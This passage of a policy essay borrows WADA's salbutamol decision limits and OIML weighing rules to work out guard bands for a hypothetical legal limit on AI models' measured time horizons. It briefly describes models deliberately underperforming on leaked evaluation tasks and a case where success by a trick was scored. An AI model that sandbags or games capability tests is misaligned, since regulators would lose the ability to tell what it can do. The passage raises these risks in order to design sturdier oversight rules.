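A regulator could reduce the effect of the shared error by replacing an 8-hour limit with a comparison, allowing any model whose time horizon is no longer than that of a named reference model on the same suite. When the suite changed, the tester would measure the reference model again, and much of the shared error would cancel. The rule would still need a guard band for the models' own errors. The tester would also need continued access to the reference model, which developers do not always provide. In January 2026, METR could not re-estimate some older models because they were no longer publicly available.

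## How doping control and weighing law set the margin in advance

A regulator that tests many AI models wants the same reading to lead to the same verdict, whoever did the testing. If each tester sets a guard band from its own uncertainty, the same reading could pass with one tester and fail with another. ILAC describes this problem among laboratories and notes that regulators often avoid it by accounting for uncertainty indirectly, through a rule that applies to every laboratory. Doping control uses a fixed guard band, and weighing law caps the uncertainty of the test.

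### Salbutamol and the 1,200 ng/mL decision limit

Athletes may inhale up to 1,600 micrograms of the asthma drug salbutamol in 24 hours, and no more than 600 in any eight hours, under the 2026 rules that German Sport University Cologne reproduces. Those rules treat a urine concentration above 1,000 ng/mL as inconsistent with permitted use.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the rules, does not let a laboratory report an adverse finding at 1,001 ng/mL. In WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian edition of its technical document on decision limits, the agency caps a laboratory's standard uncertainty for salbutamol at 10 percent of the threshold, or 100 ng/mL. It then adds a guard band of 1.645 times that figure:

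1,000 + 1.645 × 100 = 1,164.5 ng/mL

WADA rounds this up to a decision limit of 1,200 ng/mL, and a laboratory reports an adverse finding only above that limit. This is guarded rejection, the same kind of rule that protects the speeding driver. A result between 1,000 and 1,200 ng/mL counts as negative, but the laboratory advises the anti-doping authority to consider it when planning future tests.

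Rounding affects the risk more than one might expect. The last column of the table gives the chance that an athlete whose true concentration is exactly at the threshold will test above the decision limit, if the laboratory's uncertainty is the largest WADA allows.

| Substance | Threshold | Maximum standard uncertainty | Before rounding | Decision limit | Chance of exceeding it at the threshold |
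|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol | 1,000 ng/mL | 10% | 1,164.5 | 1,200 | 2.3% |
| Formoterol | 40 ng/mL | 15% | 49.9 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Morphine | 1,000 ng/mL | 15% | 1,247 | 1,300 | 2.3% |
| Pseudoephedrine | 150 µg/mL | 5% | 162.3 | 170 | 0.4% |

WADA replaced this edition with TD2022DL. ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories* summarizes the changes, none of which affects salbutamol's threshold or decision limit. German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists the newer edition with a date of 1 January 2026.

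The maximum uncertainties come mostly from a testing scheme in which WADA sends urine samples to all its accredited laboratories and compares their results. According to WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories*, some of the samples are double-blind, so the laboratory does not know what they contain. WADA considers the resulting figures conservative and expects laboratories to be able to meet them.

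Most laboratories therefore measure more precisely than the guard band requires, but they can't use a narrower one. Suppose a laboratory has a standard uncertainty of 50 ng/mL and a sample reads 1,150 ng/mL. The reading is three standard uncertainties above the threshold, so the laboratory can be 99.9 percent sure that the athlete exceeded it, but it still has to report a negative result. WADA accepts that some violations will be missed this way so that every laboratory can use the same cutoff.

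WADA states that a finding stands even if the measurement's uncertainty interval includes the decision limit. For example, if a sample reads 1,250 ng/mL with a standard uncertainty of 50, the 95 percent interval runs from 1,150 to 1,350, which includes the decision limit of 1,200. The laboratory has to show that the concentration is above the threshold of 1,000, and the decision limit already includes the margin for that. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 1,200 would count the same uncertainty twice.

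Dehydration makes urine more concentrated, so WADA raises the decision limit when the urine's specific gravity (its density relative to water) is above 1.018. At 1.022, for example, the laboratory adds 0.002 for uncertainty in the specific gravity and multiplies the decision limit by 0.024/0.020, which raises it to 1,440 ng/mL for salbutamol. Diuretics can dilute urine and hide a drug. If the laboratory finds a banned diuretic or another masking agent, the threshold and guard band generally don't apply, and any identifiable amount of salbutamol counts as an adverse finding unless the athlete has a medical exemption.

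### A shop scale and the one-third rule

Shop scales, by contrast, are tested by simple acceptance, with no guard band. OIML's Recommendation R 76 covers non-automatic weighing instruments, which need a person to operate them. When an inspector first verifies a medium-accuracy scale that weighs up to 15 kg in steps of 5 g, OIML permits an error of 2.5 g for loads up to 2.5 kg, 5 g for loads up to 10 kg and 7.5 g above that. If the inspector puts a 5 kg standard weight on the scale and finds an error of 4 g, the scale passes that test.

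Because the standard weight might be slightly wrong, R 76 limits its error to a third of the error permitted for the scale. At 5 kg, the weight may be off by no more than about 1.7 g. For weights of the most accurate classes, the inspector may apply the one-third limit to the weight's uncertainty instead of its error.

This cap covers only the weights, although people sometimes describe it as a cap on the uncertainty of the whole test. The scale's rounding and its variation from one weighing to the next add more uncertainty. In a guide to uncertainty in legal metrology, OIML (2017) distinguishes a cap on the reference standard from a cap on the whole test and says that each is usually a third or a fifth of the permitted error. It adds that under R 76 the expanded uncertainty of the whole test is not always smaller than the permitted error. The rule for fuel pumps and similar meters is stricter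 and, as ILAC notes, keeps the expanded uncertainty of the test below a fifth of the permitted error.

Capping the uncertainty of the whole test makes simple acceptance much safer. Suppose the permitted error is 5 g and the scale shows an error of 2.5 g. The specific risk of wrongly passing the scale is 0.1 percent if the expanded uncertainty is a third of the permitted error, and 16 percent if it equals the permitted error. The cap doesn't lower the risk for a scale that reads exactly at the limit, but it narrows the range of readings for which the risk is high.

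OIML recommends treating a test as failed if its uncertainty exceeds the cap. The laboratory then has to measure better, or the regulator has to permit a larger error. OIML points out that regulators sometimes overlook the need to permit a larger error and set a limit tighter than anyone can test.

Weighing law adds another margin by doubling the permitted errors once a scale is in use, so the scale in the example may then be off by 10 g at 5 kg. If it barely passed its first test with a measured error of 5 g, and the expanded uncertainty was a third of that, its true error was almost certainly less than 8 g. An inspector who returns with better weights is therefore very unlikely to fail it because of a mistake in the first test. Čop describes such conservative in-service limits as one way legal metrology allows for uncertainty.

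OIML promotes simple acceptance where the consequences of a false acceptance would not be too severe. A customer who buys apples weighed on a slightly inaccurate scale loses a few cents. That condition is harder to meet when a limit is meant to trigger safeguards on a dangerous AI system.

### When the test method defines the quantity

Some rules define a quantity partly by a named measurement procedure. Cottonseed contains gossypol, a toxin that can harm farm animals, and the official method for animal feed distinguishes free from total gossypol by the solvent used to extract it. The laboratory uses a mixture of propan-2-ol and hexane for free gossypol and dimethylformamide for total gossypol. It then treats both extracts with aniline and measures how much light they absorb at 440 nanometers.

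The solvent is therefore part of the definition of "free gossypol". A chemist who used a solvent that extracted more of the toxin would be measuring something else, not measuring free gossypol more accurately.

WADA defines the quantity to be measured but lets laboratories choose the method, provided they meet its cap on uncertainty. For salbutamol, the concentration includes the free drug and the part that the body has bound to glucuronic acid, while for ephedrine only the free drug counts. Laboratories can therefore adopt better methods without changing the quantity being measured.

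Defining a quantity by the method used to measure it removes some arguments. For Claude Opus 4.6, the uncertainty budget above includes the shape of METR's curve, errors in the human times and the treatment of failed human attempts. If a law defined the time horizon as the number that a specified version of METR's software produces from a specified set of tasks and recorded times, none of these would count as a source of error. Lawyers could dispute whether the tester had followed the procedure, but not whether a different curve would have been better.

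The doubts would still matter to anyone who wanted to know what the model could do. If a law had specified METR's software as it stood before the March 2026 correction, strong models would have kept their inflated readings. A rule that defines the time horizon by the method used to measure it needs a quick procedure for correcting mistakes, and any correction changes the quantity that the law defines.

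The choice of tasks is the hardest part to settle. If a law covered only the tasks in the suite, u would include only variation between attempts, as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max case showed. If u were then 0.1, close to the 10 percent that WADA allows for salbutamol, the factor for a 5 percent risk would be only 1.18, and a model could pass an eight-hour limit with a reading as high as 6 hours 47 minutes.

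The regulator would know no more about the model than before, even though the measurement would appear to have improved. A better rule would fix the software and the human times by definition but still include task sampling in u.

### Writing an eight-hour rule

The rule below is hypothetical, and neither METR nor the doping and weighing regulators worked out its numbers. Like WADA's document, it would have to define the quantity being measured before setting a margin. The table lists choices the rule would need to specify and how much each has changed a reading in the cases above.

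| What to name | Possible wording | What changed when the choice did |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite | Time Horizon 1.1, with its recorded human times | GPT-5 went from 138 to 214 minutes |
| Success rate | 50 percent | Claude Opus 4.6 has about 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent |
| Estimator | A dated version of METR's software | Correcting one mistake lowered horizons by up to 20 percent |
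| Agent set-up | A named scaffold, with fixed tools and computing budget | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went from 2 hours 42 minutes to under an hour |
| Scoring | Success by a trick counts as failure | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes |

The rule should also say which half of the interval to calculate u from, because a developer would otherwise choose whichever was narrower.

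WADA puts its guard band above the threshold because it most wants to avoid accusing an innocent athlete. A regulator that most wants to avoid missing a capable model needs guarded acceptance, so it divides the limit by a factor instead of adding to it. Putting the band above the limit, as WADA does, would be a serious mistake for this regulator. At a u of 0.4, the eight-hour rule would then fail only models that measured above about 15 hours 27 minutes, when it should fail every model above 4 hours 9 minutes.

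The table gives the factor that keeps false acceptance to 5 percent for each of three possible caps on u. The second row is close to the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the third is the value calculated from the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Maximum u | Factor | Highest passing reading, 4 h limit | 8 h limit | 24 h limit | True horizon with a 95% chance of passing the 8 h rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
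| 0.10 | 1.18 | 3 h 24 min | 6 h 47 min | 20 h 22 min | 5 h 45 min |
| 0.40 | 1.93 | 2 h 4 min | 4 h 9 min | 12 h 26 min | 2 h 9 min |
| 0.64 | 2.87 | 1 h 24 min | 2 h 48 min | 8 h 23 min | 58 min |

A factor of 1.93 is workable, though burdensome for developers. With a factor of 2.87, a developer would need a model with a true time horizon of less than an hour to be fairly sure of passing an eight-hour limit. The regulator should then ask whether it wants an eight-hour limit or a lower one with a smaller margin.

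Round numbers would be easier to apply, as they are in doping control. A factor of 2 keeps the risk to at most 5 percent for any u up to 0.42, and a factor of 3 does so up to 0.67. With a factor of 2, a model could legally meet the eight-hour limit if its measured time horizon is four hours or less and its u is no more than 0.42, so nobody would have to calculate a guard band. Both of METR's listings for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max meet that cap on u, and Claude Opus 4.5 on the larger suite is almost exactly at it.

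WADA can set its caps so that a competent laboratory will normally meet them. Setting such a cap is harder for AI models, because u depends on the model as well as the tester and tends to grow as a model approaches the top of the suite's usable range. But the cap matters only for a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, so it fails an eight-hour rule with a factor of 2 however wide its interval is. Only a model that measures under four hours needs to meet the cap, and the suite has many more tasks of that length. If such a model's u exceeded the cap, the regulator could follow OIML's approach and withhold the pass until someone measured the model better.

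The regulator could try to avoid the factor by copying the weighing rule. It would use simple acceptance and require the expanded uncertainty to be within a factor of one and a third, roughly equivalent to the one-third cap, which means a u of about 0.14. A model that measured six hours would then have a 2 percent chance of being over eight hours, compared with 24 percent at a u of 0.4. But if uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent tasks, getting from 0.4 to 0.14 would take about eight times as many tasks. A regulator can permit a larger error on a shop scale if nobody can test the smaller one, but raising the limit on a dangerous capability wouldn't make it safe.

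A fixed factor also removes a reason to measure well. If a tester reduced u to 0.2 and a model measured five hours, the model would have a 99 percent conformance probability at eight hours but would still fail a rule with a factor of 2. WADA accepts the equivalent error with salbutamol, where it clears athletes who were probably over the threshold, but this rule would penalize developers whose models were almost certainly within the limit. The regulator could publish a second factor of 1.4 for any u up to 0.2, which would raise the highest passing measurement to about 5 hours 43 minutes and give developers a reason to pay for more tasks.

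WADA bases its caps on results from many laboratories that test the same samples, and no similar comparison exists for time horizons. Until several teams have measured the same models independently, a cap can cover only the uncertainty that METR's bootstrap captures. The wider uncertainty budget for Claude Opus 4.6 had a u of 0.57, which would need a margin of a factor of about 2.6.

### Replacing a suite that has aged or leaked

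A law that names a task suite may be out of date soon after it takes effect, since Time Horizon 1.1 became too short for the leading models within months. Legal metrology is a discouraging precedent because it revises its standards slowly. The edition of R 76 with the one-third rule dates from 2006. NCWM's *2025 Weighing and Belt Conveyor Sector Meeting Report* (2025) reports slow progress on a new edition, with 56 pages of comments on the latest draft and no clear publication date. Delak, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the last activity as November 2025.

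However, this objection has less force when the limit is fixed. METR needs longer and longer tasks to measure the best models, but a regulator with an eight-hour limit needs to know only whether a model is above or below eight hours. The regulator can still use a suite with plenty of tasks around that length after the leading models have reached 100 hours, just as weights made for shop scales remain useful when trucks get heavier. It would need longer tasks only if it raised the limit.

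Leaked tasks are a more lasting problem. A developer who knows the tasks could train a model to fail them while keeping its abilities elsewhere. A guard band does not prevent this, because its width is based on random error, and a model can underperform by far more than a factor of 2. This is more dangerous than the usual worry that developers will train on the tasks and get a reading that is too high. Under an upper limit, a high reading can lead to a false rejection, so developers have a strong reason to avoid it.

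Keeping the tasks private and replacing them regularly would each make this harder. Another measure could be borrowed from doping control, where an athlete whose sample contains a masking agent, such as a diuretic, loses the benefit of the threshold. A developer could likewise lose the right to a pass if the tester found that someone had trained the model to underperform. Such training could be hard to detect, because a model's failure on a task may look the same whether or not it was deliberate, whereas a laboratory can identify a diuretic chemically.

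Doping control also shows that a regulator can replace technical rules quickly. The 2020 document took effect on 1 April 2021, and laboratories had to apply its successor by 1 January 2022. ONAD Monaco reports that WADA's executive committee approved the new edition by postal vote less than three months before that deadline. But that revision mostly clarified how to report results, whereas a new task suite can change what "eight hours" means.

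The regulator could deal with this by measuring several models on both suites and adjusting the limit. For the five strongest models that METR re-estimated in January 2026, time horizons rose by a geometric mean factor of 1.23. To stay equally strict for models like these, a four-hour limit on the old suite would have become about 4 hours 55 minutes on the new one. The five ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1.55, which gives the mean a standard uncertainty of roughly 7 percent. That is small compared with a u of 0.4, but a regulator that replaced its suite every year would add a similar error each time. After several replacements, the limit could drift noticeably from the original. Keeping some of the original reference models available would let the regulator check the latest suite directly against the first.

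Someone also needs the authority to make these changes. If a statute named Time Horizon 1.1, replacing the suite would take new legislation, but naming "METR's current suite" would let a private organization tighten or loosen a legal limit by adding tasks. A middle course could follow WADA, whose laboratory standard gives binding force to technical documents that the agency can reissue. The statute would set the limit in hours and the acceptable risk of false acceptance. A public body would publish the suite version, the software, the cap on u and the factor in a dated document, which would apply to every model tested before the next edition.
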